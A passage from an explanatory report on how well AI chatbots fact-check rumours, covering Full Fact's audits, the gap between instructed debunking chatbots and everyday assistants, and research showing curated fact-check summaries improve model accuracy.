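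The charity found worse errors when it asked about fresh rumours. Full Fact (2026) recorded 39 major errors over five months, some of which the chatbots later corrected. The count depends on how many questions staff asked, so it is not an error rate. One rumour involved a picture of a wrecked cabin window on a Ryanair plane, which circulated after a passenger was nearly sucked out in July. Full Fact's *Fake image of Ryanair plane after passenger was nearly sucked out* established, partly from an invisible watermark, that the picture was AI-generated, but most of the chatbots the charity asked called it real. Chatbots gave misinformation both before and after the charity published its fact-checks, so a published correction does not guarantee a correct answer.

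### A debunker and an assistant do different jobs

These audits do not contradict the high accuracy of the debunking chatbots, because the researchers had told those chatbots which side to take. An AI that always argues against the claim it is given is right whenever the claim is false. In the experiments on promotion, an automated fact-checker rated 91% of participants' theories false and 2% true, so the instruction to debunk was enough to put the AI on the right side nearly every time.

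An everyday assistant has to decide whether a claim is true, and often it is. When Grok gave X users a clear verdict on a post they had questioned, it rated about half of the posts true. A chatbot with the debunkers' instructions to persuade people out of what they believe would have argued against accurate posts about as often as false ones. Companies therefore can't make an assistant a good corrector with those instructions alone.

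An AI that argues for the correct conclusion can still get details wrong. In the experiment where the AI had to use only true claims, the automated fact-checker still rated 4.0% of the debunking claims false. With about 12 checkable claims per conversation, roughly two in five conversations could contain a false claim. The fact-checker is also an AI, with web access, so it may have wrongly rated some claims false.

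*Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (2025) tested models on claims that PolitiFact, an American fact-checking site, had already rated. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* reports that extended reasoning and web search were not enough, but that accuracy rose sharply when the researchers gave the models summaries of relevant fact-checks. With the summaries, the best model scored 0.90 out of 1 on macro F1, a measure that counts both missed and mistaken verdicts and gives each category of verdict equal weight.

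The models' own searches had found mostly credible sources, so the main problem seems to have been picking out and applying the relevant evidence. In their experiments on the Trump and Kirk shootings, Costello and colleagues did part of that work for the AI by putting a vetted summary of the news in its instructions. This method depends on somebody having already checked the claim, which is least likely in the first hours of a rumour, when users also know the least and so are least able to judge the chatbot's answer.
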